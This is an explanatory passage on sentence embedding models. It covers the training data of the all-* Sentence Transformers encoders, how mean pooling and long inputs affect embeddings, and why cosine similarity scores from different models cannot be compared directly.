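The best-known encoders trained in this way came from a community project that Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, organised in 2021. Its stated aim was to train the best sentence embedding model ever, using a billion pairs. The larger of the two main models, all-mpnet-base-v2, starts from MPNet, a relative of BERT, and produces vectors of 768 numbers. The smaller, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 6 layers and about 22.7 million weights, and produces vectors of 384 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* recommends the larger model for quality and describes the smaller as five times faster. The smaller model remains popular, with well over 200 million downloads a month according to *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a reference page from the software company Superlinked.

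Both models average the token vectors, and both cut off long inputs without warning. The limit is 384 word pieces (somewhat under 300 English words) for the larger model and 256 for the smaller. According to Hugging Face's model card for *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the developers cut the training texts at 128 tokens, so the larger model accepts passages three times as long as any used in its contrastive training.

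The card lists 1,170,060,424 training pairs, but the model did not go through all of them. It trained for 100,000 steps with 1,024 pairs each, or about 102 million draws. The number of draws from each source depended on a set of weights. The Hugging Face user espejelomar, in *Add new SentenceTransformer model*, uploaded such weights together with the training script of an encoder that has the same starting network, vector size and input limit as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Grouping the datasets by how their two texts are related gives a very different picture from the raw counts:

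| Relation between the two texts | Main sources | Share of the pairs | Share of the sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment and a reply | Reddit | 62% | 7% |
| Two papers linked by citation, or a title and its abstract | S2ORC, SPECTER | 18% | 10% |
| Parts of one question page, or duplicate questions | Stack Exchange | 6% | 39% |
| A question and an answer or further details | MS MARCO, Yahoo, Amazon and others | 7% | 37% |
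| Two versions of a question | WikiAnswers, Quora | 7% | 3% |
| Entailment, with a contradiction as hard negative | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| Other, such as captions, code and shortened sentences | various | 0.2% | 3% |

Reddit dominates the collection but not the training. At these weights, a run of 100,000 steps would use about 1% of the Reddit pairs and go through the NLI triplets more than five times. Question pages and question–answer pairs would make up about three quarters of the draws.

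The script also fills each training step from a single dataset, and most Stack Exchange sites have their own datasets. The wrong answers to a cooking question are therefore other posts about cooking. This provides fairly hard negatives without a search for them, and it prevents the model from finding the right match by recognising a site's style. Each batch also contains only one kind of relation, so the encoder learns to match replies in one step and duplicate questions in another, updating the same weights each time.

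### The pairs define similarity

The InfoNCE loss raises the cosine similarity of whichever texts are paired in the training data, so the choice of pairs determines what the model treats as similar. Sentence Transformers' *Training Overview* illustrates this with two headlines, "Apple launches the new iPad" and "NVIDIA is gearing up for the next GPU generation". A model for sorting news by subject should place them close together because both are technology stories, while a model for STS should place them far apart because they report different events.

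The same goes for the relations in the table above. "London has 9,787,426 inhabitants at the 2011 census" answers "How big is London" but does not mean the same thing. An encoder that Sentence Transformers trained on 215 million question–answer pairs gives the two a cosine of 0.61, compared with 0.47 for the question and a sentence about London's financial district. Duplicate questions, however, should be interchangeable. An entailed sentence may leave out most of what the sentence entailing it states, and a reply only has to be something a person would write in response.

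Some of these relations conflict. Training pulls a Reddit reply and the comment above it together as a positive pair, even when the reply denies the comment, but it pushes an NLI sentence and its contradiction apart because the contradiction is a hard negative. The all-* models were trained on both kinds of data, so their embeddings reflect some compromise between the two. Reddit counts for almost five times as much as NLI in the sampling weights above, though many replies do not contradict anything.

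Cosine similarity also has properties that some of the relations lack:

- It is the same in both directions. "Some men are playing a sport" follows from the sentence about the soccer game but not the other way round, and the cosine can't express the difference.
- Every text has a cosine of 1 with itself. A question does not answer itself, yet in a collection that contains the question as well as its answer, a search by cosine returns the question first.
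- Two texts that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. If "Yes, take the job" and "No, turn it down" each have a cosine of 0.9 with the post they reply to, their cosine with each other is at least 0.62.

One space can still serve all these relations fairly well, probably because a reply, an answer, a duplicate or an entailed sentence is usually about the same topic as its partner. Training on every dataset therefore pulls texts on the same topic together. The datasets are much less consistent about whether a denial, a change of direction or a missing detail should matter, so the encoder probably handles topic best and these finer distinctions less reliably.

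Developers still train separate models for uses where one relation matters most. Sentence Transformers lists LaBSE for finding translations in 109 languages, but warns that it works less well for judging the similarity of sentences that are not translations of each other. SPECTER, trained on citations, finds related scientific papers. Further training can also change how similar an existing model rates two sentences. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained all-mpnet-base-v2 to separate sentences from their negations. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, but the model's average score on a set of search tasks also fell, from 43.1 to 35.8.

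### Encoders built on large language models

Newer encoders start from much larger networks. Qwen3-Embedding, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and starts from the company's Qwen3 language models. Google's Gemini Embedding, from the same year, starts from Gemini. Encoders built on these larger networks cover many more languages and subjects, and they usually accept much longer inputs. Qwen3-Embedding is still in regular use in late 2026, and the opening example in the Sentence Transformers model guide uses it. A related model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, places images and video in the same space as text.

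Most large language models are decoders, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector depends on the whole text, and Qwen3-Embedding uses it as the embedding. Gemini Embedding averages the token vectors, as Sentence-BERT does.

Language models also supply training data. The Qwen developers had a larger Qwen3 model write about 150 million pairs for the first stage of training, and Google used Gemini both to write examples and to filter existing ones. Developers of the all-* models had to use whatever relations websites happened to provide, but developers can now describe a relation and have a model write examples of it. On a small scale, Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They assumed that "I will probably go to school" is closer to "I will go to school" than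 "I will not go to school" is. This assumption is reasonable, but it was the researchers' choice, and it now affects which sentences the encoder treats as similar.

Instructions address the conflict between relations more directly. The user puts a description of the task before the text, and the encoder produces a different vector for the same text depending on the task. INSTRUCTOR, an early such encoder, takes prompts such as "Represent the Medicine sentence for clustering". It leaves the instruction tokens out of the average, but they still affect the other tokens' vectors through self-attention.

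Separate instructions for queries and documents also remove one of the problems with cosine. A question gets different vectors when encoded as a query and as a document, so the cosine between them no longer has to be 1, and an answer can rank above a copy of the question. But the user has to choose the instruction before encoding. Someone who has stored a million vectors for search and then wants to group the texts by sentiment has to encode them all again to benefit from a new instruction.

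### Vectors that can be shortened

Large encoders tend to produce long vectors, which take up space. Ten million vectors of 1,024 numbers occupy about 41 gigabytes at four bytes per number. In an ordinary embedding, no coordinate is more important than another by design, so there is no obvious part to leave out. Matryoshka training, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, puts the most useful information first. It computes the loss several times for each batch, for example on the first 64, 128, 256 and 512 coordinates and on all 768, and adds up the results:

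total loss = w₆₄L₆₄ + w₁₂₈L₁₂₈ + w₂₅₆L₂₅₆ + w₅₁₂L₅₁₂ + w₇₆₈L₇₆₈

Here L₆₄ is the contrastive loss computed from the first 64 coordinates alone, and the weights w are usually all 1. The first 64 coordinates count towards all five terms and the last 256 towards only one, so training favours early coordinates that work without the rest. A user can then keep the first 256 of 1,024 numbers and cut the storage to about 10 gigabytes without re-encoding anything. Sentence Transformers' *Loss Overview* describes the drop in performance as not notable.

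Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, tested shortened vectors on a task unlike the usual benchmarks. They trained probes, small models that receive only the embedding, to predict how many separate propositions human annotators had found in a sentence. Given two sentences of equal length, the probes correctly identified the one with more propositions 67 to 71 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The signal remained when Li and colleagues cut the vectors to 256 numbers.

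The probe also worked as well on MiniLM, a 22-million-parameter model from 2021, as on Qwen3-Embedding models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues place MiniLM in the "pre-contrastive era", but their description fits all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had the contrastive training described above. If that is the model they used, the comparison shows that a larger backbone made no difference for this one property, but not whether contrastive training did.

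Qwen3-Embedding keeps Sentence-BERT's basic design, encoding the query and each document separately. In an example from Sentence Transformers, it turns each text into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The query "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" has a similarity score of 0.61 with a sentence about Mars, 0.44 with one about Jupiter and 0.19 with one about photosynthesis.

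## What averaging the tokens keeps and loses

Sentence-BERT and the all-* models average the final token vectors of a text. For a base-sized model, this reduces a ten-token text from 7,680 numbers to 768, and a 300-token text from 230,400 numbers to 768. In Reimers and Gurevych's tests on single sentences, averaging did at least as well as the other pooling methods. How much averaging preserves depends on how the transformer layers have changed the token vectors.

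### Word order

An average of context-free word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". BERT adds a position vector to each token at the input, but this alone doesn't make the averages differ. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the position vectors, the first sentence sums to dog + p₁ + bites + p₂ + man + p₃ and the second to man + p₁ + bites + p₂ + dog + p₃, which are the same six terms in a different order. Any trace of word order in the embedding must therefore come from the layers between the input and the average.

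Averaging can erase the difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" even when each noun's vector records its role. Suppose the layers added one fixed vector to the noun that does the biting and another to the noun that gets bitten. The two sentences would still have the same average. The averages differ only if the layers combine the word with the role. For example, being the biter could change the vector for "dog" differently from the vector for "man", or the vector for "bites" could take on features of its subject. Self-attention and the processing after it can produce both effects.

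Averaging also dilutes any change to a single token vector. If two texts of 20 tokens differ in only one token vector, their averages differ by a twentieth of that difference. A detail such as who bit whom therefore has to affect many token vectors to move the embedding far. This may be one reason why cosines barely separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases in Deng's tests, where word overlap did not help tell them apart.

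### Different token vectors, same average

Averaging also discards how the token vectors are spread around their mean. If one text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and another has (1, 0) twice, both have the mean (1, 0). Similarly, a review that mixes strong praise with strong criticism might have the same mean as one that is lukewarm throughout.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, call this second-order collapse. The mean is the first-order statistic of the token vectors, and their covariance, which describes the spread, is the second-order one. For a pair of texts, they measure the collapse as

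SOCM = (1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

To compute SOCM, each text's token vectors are first scaled so that their mean has length 1. Then d_μ is a quarter of the squared distance between the two means, which equals (1 − cosine)/2. The other term, d_Σ, is the distance between the two covariances, also on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sets of tokens spread along the same axes, d_Σ is a quarter of the summed squared differences between their standard deviations. In the example, the means coincide, so d_μ is 0. The standard deviations along the second axis are 1 and 0, so d_Σ and SOCM are both 0.25. SOCM is high when two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors.

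Hara and colleagues computed SOCM for all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 random Wikipedia texts. They compared pretrained networks with encoders made from them by contrastive training. E5 and GTE are encoder families from Microsoft and Alibaba.

| Pretrained network | Average SOCM | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
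| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Most of the trained encoders had lower values than the networks they started from, but the reductions were large only for SimCSE, E5 and GTE. The value for all-mpnet-base-v2 hardly changed, and the value for all-MiniLM-L12-v2, the 12-layer relative of the popular 6-layer model, got worse. On passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and the Nomic encoder had higher values than their starting networks.

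Where SOCM fell, the token vectors within each text had moved closer together. If they are nearly identical, both covariances are close to zero and can't differ by much. Hara and colleagues prove that this concentration can arise in a simplified transformer layer with one attention operation. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed and the incoming token vectors as random draws from one bell-shaped distribution with a nonzero mean. It also needs conditions on three quantities:

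- λ, a bound on how much of the incoming spread remains in the output of the attention step, must be below 1.
- r must be small. A transformer layer adds its input back to the attention output, and r is the spread of that input relative to the squared length of the mean of the sum.
- C must be small. It is the factor by which the rest of the layer, which processes each token separately, increases the relative spread.

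The relative spread of the outgoing vectors (their average squared distance from the mean, divided by the squared length of the mean) is then less than 4rC. By a second theorem, if the relative spread is below ε in both texts, the SOCM measure is below ε/2.

In the real networks, λ was below 1 in every layer of both BERT and GTE-base, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The two models differed more clearly in r, which dropped towards zero in GTE-base's last layer. Hara and colleagues suggest that this happens because contrastive training scores only the average, so a feature that helps with matching is most useful when all the tokens share it. They leave open whether this is the cause.

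Low SOCM shows only that averaging loses little of what is in the final token vectors. It doesn't show how well those vectors represent the text. If the layers gave every token of every text the same vector, SOCM would be 0 and the embeddings would be useless. Across the 12 models, those with lower SOCM tended to have better average results on a benchmark of 41 English tasks (Spearman correlation −0.68). However, four of the 12 are the pretrained networks, which nobody had trained to produce useful averages, so some of this correlation may reflect the benefit of contrastive training.

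### Why long texts drift together

Embeddings of long texts tend to be closer to one another than embeddings of short ones. One explanation, often called length collapse, is that self-attention becomes less selective as a text grows. Suppose one token is especially relevant to another and has an attention score 3 points above the rest, which all score the same. The softmax gives it a weight of 0.69 among 10 tokens, but only 0.04 among 500. Every token in the long text then receives nearly the same blend of the whole text, which preserves what the tokens have in common and weakens their differences. After several layers, the token vectors to be averaged retain little that is distinctive.

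*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this flattening in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, attention weights become more uniform and tokens cluster as the input grows. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that increases slowly with input length can counteract both effects.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that length is not the main cause. They attribute most of the effect to averaging over changes of topic within a text. Their first theorem treats a text's embedding as the average of k sentence vectors, each of length 1. If s is the average cosine between the sentences, the average cosine between a sentence and the whole text is

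√(s + (1 − s)/k)

| Sentences in the text | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The embedding of a whole text is only slightly farther from its typical sentence at 50 sentences than at 2 if the sentences are similar (s = 0.8), but it is already far away at 10 if they are varied (s = 0.2).

Real encoders don't average separately computed sentence vectors, so Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on ten-sentence texts encoded in one pass. The sentences were consecutive, scattered through one document or drawn at random from the whole collection. Across five encoders and five collections, the variety of the sentences correlated at 0.82 to 0.99 with the average distance between the text and its sentences.

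The same arithmetic shows why mixed texts also approach each other. Take two texts of k sentences each, all drawn at random from a collection in which two sentences have an average cosine of s. The cosine between the two averages is roughly

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

With s = 0.2, the cosine similarity is 0.2 for single sentences, 0.71 for texts of 10 sentences and 0.93 for texts of 50. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the sentences and leaves what they share. The dot product of the two average vectors stays at about 0.2, but the vectors get shorter as the texts get longer, and cosine similarity divides by their lengths. If the sentences shared nothing (s = 0), longer texts would not become more similar.

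### Repeated, consecutive and random sentences

To separate length from content, Gao and colleagues lengthened every sentence in a collection to 2, 5 and 10 sentences, either by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences from the same collection. They measured the average cosine distance between the resulting texts. On abstracts of scientific papers, with the encoder bge-large, the distance fell slowly with repetition and faster with consecutive sentences. With random sentences, the total fall was about three times as large as with repetition. The general pattern was the same for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and for two other encoders.

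Texts of ten consecutive sentences are about as long as texts of ten random ones, so the difference between their results is good evidence that variety matters independently of length. The comparison with repetition is less conclusive. Repeating a sentence ten times makes ten copies of every token, so in the attention example the copies of the relevant token would still get a combined weight of 0.69, apart from any effect of position. Repetition therefore removes both the flattening of attention and the change of topic, and we can't tell from it which one causes the larger fall seen in the other conditions. A fairer test of length would use long texts that stay on one topic without repeating themselves.

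Gao and colleagues also define a score for change of topic, called semantic shift. It is the sum of the cosine distances between neighbouring sentences, multiplied by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. The score is zero for repeated sentences and tends to be higher for random sentences than for consecutive ones, in line with the results. But it also grows with the number of sentences, because the first factor is a sum.

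They then tested how lengthening the texts affected search. For each of 1,000 sentences, they found the nearest neighbours in the original collection and checked whether the lengthened versions of those neighbours still ranked first. The top result is normally the sentence itself. When they lengthened texts by repetition, its lengthened version remained the top result 98 to 100 per cent of the time. When they used consecutive sentences from the abstracts instead, the top result stayed the same with bge-large in 72 per cent of cases for texts of two sentences and 42 per cent for texts of ten. With random sentences, the figures were 72 and 57 per cent.

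At ten sentences, mixing random sentences harmed the top result less than using consecutive ones, although Gao and colleagues summarise their results as showing the opposite. The test also overstates the harm in both conditions, because most sentences in a collection of ten-sentence texts occur in about ten texts, but only the text that starts with the sentence counts as correct. When the sentences are consecutive, neighbouring texts share up to nine of their ten sentences, which probably explains why the encoder confuses them so often.

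### Whole documents, cut documents and chunks

A document that exceeds an encoder's input limit has to be truncated or split. The all-* models truncate by default. The 6-layer MiniLM model has a limit of 256 tokens, so it drops about four fifths of a 1,000-word article and gives identical embeddings to two reports that open with the same 200-word summary, whatever follows. Truncation is reasonable for news stories, which usually start with the main point, but risky for contracts or interview transcripts.

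Newer encoders accept thousands of tokens. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) compares searches over whole web pages with searches over pages split into short passages, using questions on subjects such as biology and economics. It measures results by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. E5-Mistral, an encoder built on a large language model, scored 15.8 with passages and 44.2 with whole pages. The paper attributes such gains to longer context windows, but there are also fewer whole pages than passages, which makes the search easier. Longer context windows can't explain the gains of encoders that read fewer than 512 tokens, which improved by more than a Nomic encoder that reads 8,000 (14.9 to 18.1).

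Embedding a long document whole also dilutes its details. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.8 with one sentence in a document and 0.1 with each of the other 19, and the sentences have an average cosine of 0.3 with each other. Under simple averaging, the query's cosine is only 0.23 with the whole document, but 0.40 with a chunk of four sentences that includes the relevant one. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) introduces a measure of this loss, the Evidence Dilution Index, which compares the query's similarity to the whole document with its similarity to the document's best chunk. The paper also proposes a way to combine evidence from the chunks in a single document vector without further training. The method reduced dilution and improved search with four encoders on two benchmarks.

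The position of the relevant passage also matters. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that marks where the answer lies in each document, compares documents of similar length to separate the effect of position from that of length. Encoders favoured information near the beginning, and more strongly in longer documents. Averaging gives every token vector equal weight, so in encoders that average, this bias must already be present in the token vectors. Results on documents of more than 1,536 tokens correlated poorly with scores on a general embedding benchmark, so a high score on that benchmark is little help in choosing an encoder for long texts.

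Splitting documents into chunks limits both problems but requires storing several vectors per document. The usual method cuts after a fixed number of tokens or sentences. If changes of topic cause most of the harm, cutting where the topic changes makes more sense. Gao and colleagues' splitter adds sentences to a chunk one at a time and starts a new chunk when the next sentence would push the semantic shift above a threshold, which it sets separately for each document. They compared its cuts with the real paragraph breaks in scientific abstracts, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious breaks. At about three sentences per chunk, the splitter scored 0.47, compared with 0.25 for fixed-length chunks and 0.21 for a common method that cuts wherever two neighbouring sentences differ most. At about seven sentences, its lead over fixed-length chunks was smaller (0.25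 against 0.19). They did not test whether the better cuts improve search.

Smaller chunks are not always better, because a sentence may depend on the text around it. If a chunk begins "It closed two years later" and the name of the factory is in the previous chunk, an encoder that reads the chunks separately cannot include the name in the second chunk's embedding.

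## What a cosine score does and does not mean

Averaging makes the vectors of mixed texts more similar because it keeps what their sentences have in common. In many models, the vectors share a large component even before averaging, which raises the cosine of every pair, including pairs of unrelated texts.

### A component that every vector shares

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a dot product of 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.9. This similarity comes entirely from the shared 3 in the first coordinate. Subtracting (3, 0, 0) from both leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If every text's vector in a collection starts with a 3, that coordinate can't distinguish one text from another, but it still gives most pairs a high score. Researchers often measure this crowding, called anisotropy, as the average cosine of random pairs.

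A shared component doesn't necessarily change a ranking. The cosine is 0.9 between (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and 0.8 between (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). Subtracting the shared component, (3, 0, 0), lowers these scores to 0 and −1 but keeps their order. The order can change when the rest of the vector varies in size. The cosine between (3, 0.1, 0) and (3, 0, 0.1) is 0.999, higher than the 0.96 between (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1). After the subtraction, the first pair has a cosine of 0 and the second 0.89.

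To find the source of the crowding, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which gives 0.9, 0 and 0 in the first example. They then averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the 11th of BERT's 12 layers, the average cosine was 0.51, and one of the 768 coordinates contributed 88 per cent of it. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, one coordinate contributed over 99 per cent. In the context-free word vectors they tested, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth.

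A large but constant coordinate mostly shifts the scores, while one that varies a lot also determines which pairs score highest. To separate the two effects, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate and compared the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones in BERT's 11th layer, 21 per cent in its final layer, and 99.8 per cent in word2vec, the word vectors of Mikolov and colleagues.

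The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so the cosine between two tokens can depend mainly on a number that the model barely uses. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

### Centring, standardising and whitening

Centring subtracts the average vector of a large sample from every vector, as in the example above. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate varies more than another. Whitening goes one step further and removes the correlations between coordinates. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the formula

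ŝ = (s − m) U D^(−1/2)

where s is a sentence vector and m is the average vector. Multiplying by U rotates the vectors onto the directions in which the sample varies independently, and D holds the variance along each of these directions. Dividing by the square roots of the variances gives every direction a variance of 1.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several such corrections by comparing cosines with human similarity ratings for word pairs. Standardising worked best and helped in nearly every layer of every model. Centring alone helped most models, but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much to be corrected by subtracting a constant.

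Whitening gives directions that mostly reflect noise as much weight as those that reflect the topic, so its value depends on what the dominant directions contain. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening improved STS results for embeddings from BERT and Meta's LLaMA but worsened them for OpenAI's embeddings, and concludes that it generally doesn't work for fine-tuned models. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) found a similar pattern in code search. Full whitening greatly improved the results of two base models but, on most datasets, worsened those of two models trained for the task. A milder version, which limits how much whitening amplifies the low-variance directions, helped in almost every case.

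Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, removed the ten directions of highest variance from the embeddings of 19 encoders. The average correlation between cosine scores and human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 in the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance. It fell by 0.014 in the other ten, most of them contrastively trained, presumably because those directions carry useful information in these encoders.

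These corrections can also change a study's conclusions, and centring can reverse a real effect. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) whitened word vectors before testing them for biased associations, which raised GPT-2's effect size on a test about health from −0.01 to 1.55. Anisotropy did not predict how many results would change. RoBERTa, whose anisotropy was 0.95, and GloVe, whose anisotropy was 0.19, each had one result that gained or lost statistical significance.

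### What a classifier can use and cosine cannot

In their 2019 evaluation of Sentence-BERT, Reimers and Gurevych tested the same kinds of vectors on STS, using cosine similarity, and on SentEval, a set of seven classification tasks, using a logistic regression classifier trained on the vectors. Some of the rankings reversed between the two evaluations.

| Sentence vector | STS by cosine (correlation × 100) | SentEval with a classifier (accuracy, %) |
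|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 61.32 | 81.52 |
| BERT, average of tokens | 54.81 | 84.94 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 71.22 | 85.10 |
| Sentence-BERT, base | 74.89 | 87.41 |

The two columns have different units, so only the rankings within them can be compared. Averaged BERT vectors are clearly worse than GloVe on STS but better on SentEval, where they almost match the Universal Sentence Encoder. Reimers and Gurevych attribute this difference to SentEval's classifier, which can weight dimensions unequally.

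The comparison is confounded because the tasks differ as well as the method. Six of the SentEval tasks classify single sentences or phrases, mostly by sentiment. The seventh is paraphrase recognition, where BERT still scores lower than GloVe, with 69.45 against 72.87 per cent. Timkey and van Schijndel provide better evidence for the explanation, because they kept the vectors and the human ratings the same and improved the agreement just by rescaling the coordinates.

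Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, by its classification-token vector and by the vector of one random token. They then trained a simple classifier on 216 linguistic tasks to check whether vectors with a high cosine also performed equally well.

In Electra, a relative of BERT, the average vector and the classification-token vector were almost at right angles, yet they scored 0.93 and 0.88 on a task about the gender of pronouns. The random token's vector had a very high cosine with the average but scored only 0.68. In RoBERTa, the average and classification-token vectors had a high cosine with each other but scored 0.70 and 0.34. A network trained to recognise phrase structure from Electra's average vectors also worked on its classification-token vectors, so both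 hold this information in the same form.

Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic features lie in weighted combinations of dimensions, which cosine does not pick out. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but a classifier that uses only the first coordinate treats them as identical. However, their experiments compare different vectors for the same sentence and leave out encoders fine-tuned for similarity. The results show that a low cosine doesn't rule out shared information, but not that the cosine between two Sentence-BERT embeddings is uninformative.

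### How contrastive training spreads the vectors

Contrastive training changes the geometry itself, which reduces the need for later corrections. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the change with two measures, both for vectors scaled to length 1. Alignment is the average squared distance between the vectors of matching texts. Uniformity measures how evenly the vectors of all texts spread over the available directions:

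uniformity = log( average of e^(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) )

Here f(x) and f(y) are the vectors of two random texts. Lower is better for both measures. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine. If every random pair had a cosine of 0.55, the squared distance would be 0.9 and the uniformity −1.8, compared with a uniformity of −4 if every pair had a cosine of 0.

The average cosine alone is a poor measure of spread. If half of all texts had one vector and the other half had its opposite, the average cosine would be 0, even though the embeddings would distinguish only two kinds of text. The uniformity of this arrangement would be −0.69, far from −4.

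Wang and Isola prove that, as the number of negatives grows, the contrastive loss (after subtracting a term that depends only on that number) approaches

−(1/τ) × average cosine of matching pairs + average over x of log( average over x′ of e^(cos(x, x′)/τ) )

where x and x′ are random texts and τ is the temperature. The first part is lowest when matching texts have identical vectors. The second is lowest when the vectors spread perfectly evenly, if the encoder can achieve that. A component shared by all vectors increases the second part, so training tends to shrink it. The two goals conflict, because an encoder that gave every text the same vector would have perfect alignment and the worst possible uniformity.

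The evidence that good embeddings need both alignment and uniformity comes mainly from images. Wang and Isola took an image encoder trained at a poor temperature and continued training it on one measure or both. Its classification accuracy fell when they optimised only one and rose when they optimised both. They also trained encoders on the two measures instead of the contrastive loss. This worked slightly better on images but worse on text, where the best such encoder reached 73.8 per cent accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, against 77.5 for the contrastive loss, and 81.0 against 83.9 on product reviews. So the paper's summary, that the two measures do as well as the contrastive loss or better, doesn't hold for its text experiments. The contrastive loss seems to do something useful for text that the two measures don't capture.

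### The same score in different models

Contrastive training doesn't bring all encoders to the same baseline. Parupudi measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts and the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate.

| Encoder | Contrastively trained | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 0.954 | 8.4% |
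| BERT-base | no | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | 0.4% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

The average cosine between unrelated texts is above 0.6 in E5-large but far below 0.6 in all-mpnet-base. A threshold chosen for one encoder, such as "treat everything over 0.7 as a duplicate", therefore can't be reused with another.

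E5-large may give unrelated texts high cosine scores because it was trained at a low temperature. Suppose that unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.7 and a matching pair has a cosine of 1. With 1,024 candidates and a temperature of 0.05, the softmax gives the right match a probability of only 28 per cent, so training still pushes the unrelated texts away. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability is almost 100 per cent, so training barely pushes them any further.

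A cosine score is not a percentage of shared meaning. Two random texts score about 0.70 with E5-large but about 0.02 with all-mpnet-base. Scores within one model also depend on things other than meaning. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined pairs in which a word has the same meaning in two contexts. After adjusting for factors such as the word's number of senses, the expected cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of the word's frequency, or about 0.1 for a word a thousand times more common.

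The same cosine score can also arise in different ways. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) transform embeddings so that each axis is easier to interpret and each vector has large values on only a few axes. The cosine is then the sum of the similarities on each axis. A score of 0.5 could come from one strongly shared theme or from several weakly shared ones.

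A curve fitted to a sample of human-rated pairs can put one encoder's cosines on a meaningful scale by converting them into human ratings. Parupudi fitted such curves for 19 similarity measures, including cosine, which made their average errors almost the same (the standard deviation across the measures fell from 0.052 to 0.0025).

### Can cosine be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied matrix factorisation, a method for recommending items such as films. It learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Suppose a user has the vector (2, 3) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0.

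Suppose we multiply every user's second coordinate by 10 and divide every film's second coordinate by 10. The user becomes (2, 30) and the films (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate instead would make it −0.98. A training objective that depends only on the predictions does not favour any of these cosines over the others.

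Whether this freedom exists depends on regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that training adds to the prediction error. Steck and colleagues compare two common forms:

penalty 1 = λ‖ABᵀ‖²

penalty 2 = λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

X records which users chose which items, XA contains the user vectors and B contains the item vectors. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rescaling leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged, so it doesn't affect the first penalty, and any of the cosines above is possible. The second penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, so it penalizes larger user coordinates, and the cosines are unique. With the first penalty and as many dimensions as items, one permitted solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result". In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, the pattern of similarities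 between items varied greatly between reasonable rescalings.

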